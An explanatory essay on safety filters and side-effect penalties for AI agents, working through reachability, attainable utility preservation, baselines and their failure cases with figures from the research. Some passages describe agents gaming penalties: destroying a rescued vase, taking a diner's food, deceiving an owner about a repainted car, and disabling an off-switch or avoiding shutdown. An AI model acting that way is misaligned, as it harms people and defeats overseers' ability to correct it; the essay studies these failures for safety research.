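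A more accurate failure classifier doesn't necessarily make a robot safer. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a humanoid robot that places an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. They used the vision model DINOv2 to produce either a detailed description of each image or a short summary, and adjusted the model during training. The classifier that used the detailed description matched the true failures better (a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.45 for the summary). But with the filter based on that description, the robot spent an average of 4.62 steps per run in failure states, hardly fewer than the 4.98 without any filter. With the short summary, the average fell to 0.42. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the detailed description contains too many numbers for the filter to learn from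 easily. Some of the other filters they tried on this task raised violations to more than 8 per run.

### How an agent exploits an omission

If the designer of the house robot lists only the fall down the stairs as a failure, the doomed set contains just that state. The filter treats the other 41 states as equally acceptable, whether the vase is whole or broken. The filter's theoretical guarantee holds, but the robot still drives through the vase because the task reward favors that path.

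An omission is therefore more dangerous than you would expect from its share of all possible harms. Suppose each harmful shortcut has a 90% chance of being on the list, independently of the others. An agent that knows only one harmful shortcut has a 10% chance of finding it permitted. With ten shortcuts, the chance that at least one is permitted is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with fifty it is more than 99%. Real lists aren't random, and many harms save no effort. But an agent that is better at finding shortcuts needs a more complete list, even for the same task.

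How hard an omission is to repair depends on its cause. If nobody thought of broken vases, the designer can add them to the list as soon as someone does. The added work is mostly computation, because the filter in Nakamura and colleagues' method needs a new value function for each new constraint. Labelled pictures and demonstrations help with harms that are hard to define, such as spills, but they introduce the errors described above.

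The hardest omissions to fix are things that the state description leaves out. If a state records only the robot's position, the vase could be whole or broken in any state, so no failure set can separate the two cases. Santos and colleagues' robots had this problem before anyone spoke to them, because a map of shapes can't distinguish a rug from bare floor. A penalty for lost options would also miss the broken vase if it used the same states.

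Speed is another example, because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving, as Tabbara and colleagues point out in their study of vision models. A photograph taken from a car 30 metres from a wall can look the same at 10 m/s, when the car can stop in time, as at 20 m/s, when it can't. The designer has listed the crash correctly, but the filter can't detect the states that lead to it unless it also receives earlier images or a speed reading.

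### Extending the list after each mistake

The list doesn't need to be complete at the start if mistakes are cheap. Whenever the robot does something bad, its owner can add that failure to F, and the filter will prevent it from then on. If the list omits ten harms that cost €50 each, and the owner updates it after every incident, the robot can do at most €500 of damage before the list covers them all.

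If one of the ten burns the house down, correcting the list afterwards is too late. The reply assumes every mistake is recoverable and somebody notices the damage and updates the list before it happens again. A thousand robots with the same list could break a thousand vases overnight. A robot that disables its off-switch because nobody listed that as a failure may also make it harder for its owner to stop it and install the improved list.

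Engineers can safely cause some failures on purpose. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 spills before they used the filter to prevent any, and a simulated car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. This makes the reply stronger for failures that someone already suspects, as long as the simulator represents them. Deliberate failures don't help much with harms that the engineers didn't anticipate and the simulator doesn't represent.

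### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

When even a first mistake would be unacceptable, a designer can reverse the default and forbid anything unfamiliar. Permission lists for software agents do this when they block every action that nobody has approved. For a robot with a camera, it is harder to decide what counts as unfamiliar, because a world model's predictions can look normal even when its training data didn't cover the situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into a region that was missing from the training data, and the model wrongly predicts that the car will suddenly appear somewhere safe.

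Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions are usually similar for situations like those in the training data and different for others. If they differ by more than a threshold, the method adds the situation to the failure set, alongside the failures people have labelled. The recursion then computes the doomed set for both kinds of failure. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to recordings they kept out of training.

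Seo and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 trajectories of a simulated car. None of the trajectories entered the failure region, and nobody labelled that region. The filter still accepted 93% of the safe states and rejected 95% of the unsafe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, though, the filter rejected only 43% of the unsafe states, and when they lowered it by the same amount, it accepted only 85% of the safe ones.

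A harder test used camera images and a stack of three blocks. A simulated arm had to pull out the middle block so that the top one landed on the bottom one. The researchers trained the main filters on 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts and tested each from 1,000 random starts. They also built a filter from successful attempts alone, which had no labelled failures to learn from, and one with a cruder measure of disagreement that doesn't separate ignorance from ordinary randomness:

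| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both, cruder measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Both, Seo and colleagues' measure | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter trained on successes, with no labelled failures, did about as well as the one with labels. Combining the two sources of information worked better than using either alone and halved the failure rate compared with no filter. The combined filter prevented about 10 more failures per 100 attempts than the filter with labels only and left about 7 more attempts unfinished, so the robot's overall success rate rose slightly. With the cruder measure, the robot was a little safer but succeeded less often than with no filter.

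This precaution would probably reduce usefulness more outside a laboratory, because a household robot encounters unfamiliar objects all the time. Even without it, a filter can mistake safe states for unsafe ones if its training data lacks relevant examples. Nakamura and colleagues trained one on recordings of a car that only drove straight or turned left, and it classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. More data reduces such false alarms, but someone has to collect it, including examples close to failure.

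The statistical guarantee limits how often the method flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it fails to flag unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the world model can be wrong about familiar situations too.

Familiar situations can also be harmful. Suppose nobody minded broken vases when the house robot's training data was collected, so the data contains hundreds of them, none labelled as failures. The networks' predictions will closely agree about what happens when the robot walks into a vase, so the filter will allow it.

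## Measuring lost options without a list of harms

An agent that preserves options has a reason to walk around the vase even if nobody has listed a broken vase as a failure. To act on that reason, it needs a measure of the options it would lose by breaking the vase. Researchers have proposed several such measures since 2012, most of them to fix a fault in an earlier one.

### Keeping a way back

The simplest rule is the one that Moldovan and Abbeel impose on an explorer, which must be able to get home with a probability δ that the user sets. If s₀ is the home state and someone recalls the explorer at an unpredictable time T, there must be a return policy for which

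$$\Pr(\text{the agent gets back from } s_T \text{ to } s_0) \ge \delta$$

This probability reflects the explorer's ignorance of the terrain as well as chance, and a single return policy has to work despite both. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home from some place leads through a different pass on each. The explorer knows that a way home exists but not which pass to take, so going to that place isn't safe.

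Deciding whether any policy satisfies this rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, although it also forbids some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover with a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Without the rule, it soon got stuck in a crater, where it could learn very little. With δ = 0.98 it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did without the rule, and with δ = 0.70 about eleven times as much.

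Eysenbach and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulated robots. Their method learns a reset policy and uses it to block actions that the policy probably can't undo. A robot pushing a puck eventually earned as much reward as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up with a higher reward. But the designer decides what counts as a successful reset. In the walking and running tasks, the reset reward is high when the robot stands upright, so a robot that smashed a vase and got back on its feet would count as having reset successfully.

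If the starting state includes the vase, the rule protects it but also forbids making the omelette. A penalty can allow the omelette, but the designer then has to decide what to penalize.

### The same charge for one vase or a hundred

Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. With a discount γᵣ of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, time doesn't count, and R is the highest probability of ever getting there. A computer can calculate R backwards from the target, much as it calculates the safety value backwards from the failure set:

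$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y), \qquad R(y;y) = 1$$

Here p(z|x,a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z. The *unreachability* penalty for being in state s instead of the baseline state s′ is

$$d_{UR}(s;s') = 1 - R(s;s')$$

The agent receives its task reward minus β times this number, where β is the penalty weight. Choosing a baseline has its own pitfalls, but in the static house we can use the starting state.

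The problem with this penalty is that it reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible change. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that a robot would receive the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Once the robot has broken one egg, the penalty no longer discourages further damage.

The same fault appears in the gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. Even the safer push to the right is strictly irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the wrong side of it. Both routes therefore get the full penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one, which pushes the box into the corner. In a 2018 experiment, Krakovna and colleagues scaled the results so that 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 meant a box in the corner. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored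 0, the same as agents with no penalty.

### Counting the states that are lost

*Relative reachability* looks at all states instead of just the baseline, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\{R(s';y) - R(s;y),\ 0\}$$

S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. In the house, with γᵣ = 1, each reachability is either 0 or 1, so we only have to count the reachable states. At the start, with the vase whole and the switch working, the robot can reach all 42 states. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the 20 states with a whole vase (ten positions times two switch conditions), but it can still reach the other 22. If it falls down the stairs, it can reach only the state it is in.

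| Event | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to another cell | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaking the vase | 22 | 1 | 20/42 ≈ 0.476 |
| Falling down the stairs | 1 | 1 | 41/42 ≈ 0.976 |

Nobody told the robot that either event was bad. The numbers come entirely from the map of which states lead to which.

In the box gridworld, pushing the box into the corner puts every state with the box elsewhere out of reach, while pushing it to the right reduces reachability much less. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer, safer route and scored close to 1 with every baseline that Krakovna and colleagues tried. They chose the penalty weight for each measure by testing eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one with the best hidden score. A designer who doesn't know what the harm is can't choose a weight this way. The result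 therefore shows that at least one of the eight weights works for relative reachability and none works for unreachability.

Relative reachability measures losses state by state, so gains cannot cancel them out. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a world that contains only two vases and has four states. Breaking the first vase leaves as many options as breaking the second, but not the same ones. Counting options would therefore show no difference between the two outcomes, whereas relative reachability gives a loss of 1/4 when one is compared with the other.

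The measure still doesn't fully solve the problem of the hundred vases, because it penalizes breaking a hundred vases barely more than breaking ten. In the two-vase world, the penalty is 1/2 for breaking one vase and 3/4 for breaking both. Each further vase halves the number of combinations that remain, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty for breaking ten vases is about 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001.

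It also takes a lot of computation, because the exact version needs the reachability of every state from every other. For the house, that means 1,764 numbers (42²). A world with a billion states would need a billion billion. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a smaller set of representative states. They also define a version that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, since an agent in a very large world may never reach any particular state exactly.

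### Replacing states with goals

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, avoids comparing all pairs of states. The designer picks a set of *auxiliary goals*, which are reward functions that the agent never actually pursues. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s,a), the most reward it could still collect on that goal if it took action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

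$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. The denominator divides the change by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so doubling all the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect the penalty. The absolute value also penalizes the agent for becoming better at a goal. Turner and colleagues chose this mainly because of what happens when someone tries to switch the agent off. If the designer uses one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and penalizes only losses, AUP essentially becomes relative reachability.

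Turner and colleagues mostly used random goals, which assign each state a random reward between 0 and 1. With unlimited time, the robot in the house does best on such a goal by going to the reachable state with the highest reward and staying there. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), so the best reward the robot can reach averages 42/43 (0.977) at the start, 22/23 (0.957) after the vase breaks, and 0.5 after a fall. Breaking the vase therefore reduces what the robot can achieve by about 2%, and falling reduces it by about 49%.

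Relative reachability rates the fall as about twice as bad as the broken vase, but measuring with random goals rates it as more than twenty times as bad. This is because when the best state for a random goal becomes unreachable, another is usually nearly as good. The difference grows with the number of vases. In a house with ten, breaking one still scores about 0.5 under relative reachability, but lowers attainable reward by only about 0.005% under random goals.

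Other auxiliary goals would give more sensible penalties. If there were one goal for each vase, which rewarded the agent as long as that vase was whole, every broken vase would add the same penalty. Somebody would have to think of vases, but not of the ways a robot might break them. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals from an agent's earlier training. A factory robot that had learned to handle vases, clean and operate equipment would be penalized for doing anything that made these tasks harder, even while it worked on something else.

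### From lost options to unknown values

None of these measures is based directly on what people want, so the case for them depends on whether protecting many goals also protects the right one. There is a proof that it does for changes the agent can undo.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider two states, s and s′, where the agent can be sure of getting from either one to the other within k steps. For every goal R whose rewards lie between 0 and 1,

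$$\left|V_R(s) - V_R(s')\right| \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

where V_R is the best value the agent can achieve for that goal. At worst, the agent earns nothing on the way back and then carries on as if it had never left. With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, it can lose at most 9.6 points out of a possible 100. This holds for goals that nobody has thought of, which is more than any list of failures can offer.

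If an action is irreversible, the bound doesn't apply, and the argument depends on how losses are spread across goals. In a deterministic world, anything the robot can reach after an action was also reachable before it, because the robot could take that action first. With unlimited time, an irreversible change therefore either lowers a goal's attainable value or leaves it the same. This is one reason to expect attainable values to fall together. When time is limited, they can move in opposite directions, since a step towards the kitchen may be a step away from the bedroom, but such losses are small and the robot can reverse them.

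If the owner's next wish is for one particular state, and all 42 are equally likely, the relative reachability penalty of 0.476 is the probability that breaking the vase has made the wish impossible. Real wishes aren't spread so evenly. A paper cup and an urn with a grandmother's ashes could each be a single two-valued entry in the state description, and the penalty for destroying either would be the same. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that people value some states much more than others, and propose learning weights for the states from human feedback.

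Some harms don't destroy any options. A robot that plays loud music at three in the morning can always switch it off, so with γᵣ = 1 it receives no penalty. The bound for reversible changes doesn't rule out such harms either, because it limits what the agent can achieve for a goal from each state, not how much harm the agent does before it starts pursuing that goal.

### Acting before the goal is known

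An obvious question is why an agent should care about goals it doesn't have. Krakovna and colleagues answer in the 2020 paper that the owner will probably want something else afterwards. They treat the present task as the first of two, where the second begins in whatever state the first one leaves behind. While working on the first task, the agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete the second:

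$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) measures how well the agent could do that task from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and otherwise 1 − γ, the chance that the task ends at any given step.

This formula makes the assumptions behind the earlier measures easier to see. If the only possible next task is to restore the starting state, the formula rewards only reversibility. If every state is equally likely to be the next target, it accounts for every state the robot might have to reach. It then gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability, provided that the world has no chance events and the formula corrects for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues argue that single target states are enough to cover more complicated goals, because a robot that leaves two vases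 whole can also do a task that involves both.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, generalise this to any set of goals. The agent starts work without knowing its true goal, and at some random time t a person reveals it. One of their examples is a taxi driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere with quick access to many likely customers. Once the agent knows the goal, it simply pursues it as well as it can. What it should do before then is maximise

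$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\, \bar{R}(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar{V}(s_t)\right]$$

where R̄ is the average of all the possible reward functions and V̄(s) is the average, over the same goals, of the best value attainable from s. The sum is what the agent earns while it is still guessing. The last term is how well placed it is when it finds out. A side-effect penalty does roughly the same job as this last term, with the designer's imperfect reward function standing in for R̄.

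The result also suggests a penalty weight. If the person reveals the goal with probability p at each step, attainable value should count p/(1 − p) times as much as immediate reward. If the correction comes after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11. If it comes after a hundred, the weight is about 0.01. By this formula, the weight goes to zero as p approaches zero, which makes sense because an agent that never learns its true goal has no use for the options it has kept. Turner and colleagues mistakenly write that the weight goes to infinity.

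The model assumes that the person reveals the goal whatever the agent does, so it doesn't cover an agent that could prevent the correction. The designer also has to specify which goals are possible and how likely each one is, which may be as hard as writing the reward function. Turner and colleagues haven't shown that AUP or any other existing method solves their problem exactly.

### How many goals notice a loss

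In 2019, Turner and colleagues ran an early test of whether attainable values fall together, using their own version of the box gridworld. They reasoned that if the values were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "keep the box out of the corner", but they found that five were enough.

The house example shows why a few random goals can be enough. Given unlimited time, a random goal loses value from a broken vase only if its best state is among the 20 that disappear, which has a probability of 20/42. The chance that at least one of five goals is affected is 1 − (22/42)⁵, or about 96%. If an accident removed only one of the 42 states, that chance would be about 11%. Random goals therefore work well for detecting changes that affect a large share of all states, such as a box getting stuck in a corner. The experiment is much weaker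 evidence about damage that matters to very few goals, even if the owner's goal is one of them.

The 2022 paper tested the idea more directly. Turner and colleagues trained one agent with AUP and another without a penalty, stopped both after ten steps, and calculated how well each could have done on 1,000 new random goals. The score combined the reward during those ten steps with the best reward attainable afterwards. In the box gridworld, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% of the goals, with a median advantage of about 10 points.

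In another gridworld, where a person walks back and forth across the agent's route, the AUP agent scored higher on only 49% of the random goals, and the median difference was almost zero. Yet it avoided bumping into the person, and it scored 495 points higher on the goal Turner and colleagues had in mind, which was to reach the target without hitting the person. They don't know why the two gridworlds gave such different results.

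The experiments also included the reverse of the intended goal, which rewards the harm and penalises reaching the target. The AUP agent fell behind by only 2 points with the box and 20 with the person. This loss is small compared with its large advantage on the intended goal, and the agent would leave the designer free to correct a serious mistake in either direction.

### One goal in a world with billions of states

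*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test than a gridworld with a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley built it on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns also grow there, but they do not affect the reward. A hidden score measures how much the green cells differ at the end from how they would have developed without the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* said that side effects were an unsolved problem and that relative reachability and AUP were not yet ready for worlds of this size.

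Turner and colleagues applied AUP to it the following year. Random rewards for billions of separate states would have been impossible to learn, so they used a single auxiliary goal that a network produced. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the software collected images. A network then learned to compress each image into one number from which it could reconstruct the image as well as possible, and this number served as the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how to score highly on it, and then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. The comparison is with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

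| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, even though nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered. In two of the tasks the agent earned more reward with the penalty than without it, although Wainwright and Eckersley had expected that avoiding side effects would always reduce reward. Turner and colleagues suspect the penalty happened to guide the learning process.

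A much cruder penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the tasks where nothing appeared at random. However, the agent always earned less reward with this penalty, because it was penalized for moving a crate even if it could put the crate back. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

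The auxiliary goal was a number that helps to reconstruct an image, so it probably depended on the patterns in the image, which the agent was supposed to leave alone. Its results therefore don't show that almost any goal will do. Turner and colleagues also tried a goal that combined the brightness values of a reduced image using random weights. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with random new cells, but helped only slightly in the other three.

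In SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one. This is surprising because more goals had helped in the small gridworlds, and each extra goal should give the agent another chance to notice a loss. Turner and colleagues could not explain the result, but they found that goals based on more detailed summaries of the image were harder to learn, so some of the agents may have been protecting badly estimated values.

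The tests also had practical limits. In the main comparison, the agents trained on eight worlds at a time, and the researchers scored them on those same worlds. When every training run used a new world, some settings still reduced side effects without reducing reward, but in general side effects rose with the number of worlds. The penalty also doesn't make the learning itself safe, because an agent has to destroy green patterns before it learns to leave them alone. This would be a serious problem for a robot learning in someone's house.

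Turner and colleagues returned to small gridworlds for their later experiments because their score requires the best attainable value for each of the 1,000 goals, and SafeLife is far too large for those values to be calculated exactly. They left estimating the score in SafeLife to future work.

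## What the designer still has to choose

SafeLife agents with a penalty for lost options disturbed fewer green patterns, even though nobody had told them the patterns mattered. Preserving options still takes some knowledge of harm, because the designer has to decide what to compare the present state with, what a state records, how much each state counts and how heavily to weigh the penalty against the task. Some bad choices make an agent with the penalty behave worse than one without it.

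### Taking food from a diner

The starting state works as a baseline in the house because only the robot changes anything there. It doesn't work in a gridworld built by Krakovna and colleagues, where a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant moves a dish one square further after each of the agent's actions. A hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt.

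Once someone eats the sushi, every state with the sushi in it is out of reach. An agent that compares the present with the starting state is penalized for this loss, although it didn't cause it. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away, which is called *interference*. In the experiments, agents with the starting-state baseline interfered under both relative reachability and attainable utility. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time.

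The *inaction* baseline removes this problem by comparing the present with the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The diner would have eaten the sushi then too, so the agent isn't penalised for letting it happen. With this baseline, every penalty Krakovna and colleagues tested led to nearly perfect behaviour in the restaurant.

Their next gridworld has a vase on the belt, which will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so a rescued vase counts as departing from the baseline, and the agent may be penalized for it at every step. The agent can therefore do best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

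Whether an agent benefits from offsetting depends on the penalty. Relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 and a penalty only for losses doesn't cause offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and incurs no penalty. With γᵣ = 0.99, states with a broken vase count as slightly harder to reach after the rescue, and that small penalty was enough to make the agent destroy the vase. Agents penalized for gains as well as losses also put the vase back. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of thought experiments, claims that no published method fails on the conveyor belt, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

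A case in the same collection shows how offsetting could turn into deception. A robot paints its owner's car pink, as instructed. The owner would normally notice and post about it online, leaving traces in many computers and people's memories. None of this would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline it can lower its penalty by tricking the owner into not noticing the new colour.

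### When doing nothing means a crash

*Stepwise inaction* compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is therefore penalized only once for each change, when it makes the change. After it has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back on the belt would be a new change and bring a new penalty. The agent also isn't penalized when the belt carries the sushi along, because the belt keeps moving when the agent skips an action. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in both gridworlds.

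Checking an action's effects only right after it happens can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, skipping an action would no longer save it. Researchers therefore compare two predicted futures, called *inaction rollouts*. In one, the agent takes its action and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

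The addition doesn't give the agent a reason to prevent harm that its earlier actions set in motion. In a 2020 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the prediction assumes it will do nothing afterwards. It gets this penalty even if it closes the door a moment later. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes a more alarming version, in which a system has built a working nuclear power plant but hasn't yet added its safety features. Without further work, the plant will soon release radiation, and a stepwise baseline counts that release as the default outcome.

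The rollouts can also be misleading. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing after its current action can't complete any manoeuvre. For example, it can jump but can't prepare its landing, so every jump looks like a fall.

The problem is even worse in driving. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash at any moment if the agent does nothing. If the agent spills coffee on the seat, it receives no penalty, because hardly any state with a clean seat is reachable after a crash, so the spill loses no options compared with the baseline of doing nothing. A penalty that also counts gained options penalizes the agent for staying on the road, because every turn of the wheel keeps open options that a crash would have closed.

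A better default for a car would be to follow the road, but that wouldn't help a robot cook. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for each task, though this takes time and isn't always possible. The older inaction baseline doesn't help if the agent takes over the wheel from a person, because the car is already moving when the comparison starts. Lindner and colleagues consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. This matters because control engineers mostly work on such systems, and their safety filters need no default action. A filter for the car would instead compute which steering avoids the crash.

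### Undoing damage without undoing the task

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only closing the door is good. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper argues for going back to using a baseline that runs from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door, and for relying on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. In the conveyor-belt world, the designer would reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, so the agent would lose reward by breaking it.

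Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of finishing. Many tasks, such as trading shares all day, have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, discusses another repair (Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum LessWrong). Whenever the agent earns a reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state. In the conveyor-belt world, the baseline would restart with the vase safely off the belt. On the way to the shop, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the baseline still contains a closed door and an intact vase. The repair works only if rewards are rare, because an agent that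 earns something at every step restarts the baseline each time, which is stepwise inaction again.

### An agent with no task

The 2020 paper also gives interference an exact definition. Recall that its agent earns an auxiliary reward for being able to complete a possible next task. To test for interference, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero, so that the agent earns only this auxiliary reward. The value of a policy π is then

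$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{aux}(s_k)\right]$$

Let π′ be the *baseline policy*, which describes the default course of action, such as doing nothing. The auxiliary reward creates an *interference incentive* if there is any policy π for which

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In other words, an agent without a task should have nothing to gain by departing from the default.

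Their smallest example has two states, which we can think of as "food on the plate" and "food eaten". By default, the diner eats the food. The agent can prevent this by holding on to the plate. While it holds on, both states remain attainable, at the cost of one step's delay if the next task turns out to need the food eaten. The algebra gives an interference incentive whenever

$$F(\text{on the plate}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten})$$

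where F is the probability that the next task requires that state. With γ = 0.99, the agent lets the diner eat only if tasks that need the food eaten are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need it on the plate. A designer who has no idea what the next task will be and makes both equally likely gets an agent that takes people's lunch.

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. When the next task begins, both agents head for its goal, and the real agent earns the reward only once both have arrived. If it needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is

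$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

The reference agent let the diner eat, so it can never reach a goal that needs the food on the plate. The real agent therefore earns nothing for that goal, even if it stops the diner from eating. This provably removes the incentive to interfere. Because max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, the agent can't earn more than it would by following the baseline policy, which makes n equal to n′.

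The proof covers only worlds without chance. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, and the next task needs the vase. If a program simulates the real agent and the reference agent separately, both find an intact vase with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the real agent does nothing. If the real agent blocks the visitor's way, the probability rises to 0.9, so it again has an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare the real agent with a reference agent that faces the same chance events. A simulator can do this by reusing the random numbers, but they don't know how to do it in the real world.

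They tested the method in gridworlds, including a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins. Coins disappear when the agent takes them, so every successful run is irreversible. Boxes stand in the way, and the agent can save time by pushing them against walls, where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run:

| Added reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
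|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The choice of baseline matters only in the sushi restaurant, the only environment where something changes without the agent causing it. Rewarding the ability to return to the start avoids interference there, but only because the agent can't return to the start whatever it does, so the reward is always zero. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The network that replaced it still got about one box stuck per run, so approximating the reward brought back about a third of the damage.

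The designer also has to supply the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues leave this choice outside the scope of their paper, but they say the policy should describe what happens by default, whether or not that is good.

### What a state records

A penalty can't protect a vase that the state description leaves out, but recording as much as possible can lead to penalties for harmless changes. Suppose a robot vacuums a room that contains a vase and ten specks of dust, and the state description has an entry for the vase and for each speck, giving 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible states. Breaking the vase puts half of them out of reach, while vacuuming up all the dust leaves only two within reach. Relative reachability therefore gives breaking the vase a penalty of 0.5 and cleaning a penalty of 0.999. If the designer leaves out the dust, the robot can clean freely and is penalized only for breaking the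 vase. Deciding that dust doesn't matter is easy, but it is still a judgement about value.

*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* gives an extreme example of the problem, in which a system cools a data centre. The atmosphere is chaotic, so anything the system does will eventually change the position of almost every air molecule and the weather on any given day. If states record molecules, cooling the building normally and starting an ice age count as equally large changes. The system should instead record something like average temperatures by region. But averages can still miss some harmful changes. In a companion example, the system could send hurricanes to industrial countries instead of empty land without changing the total number.

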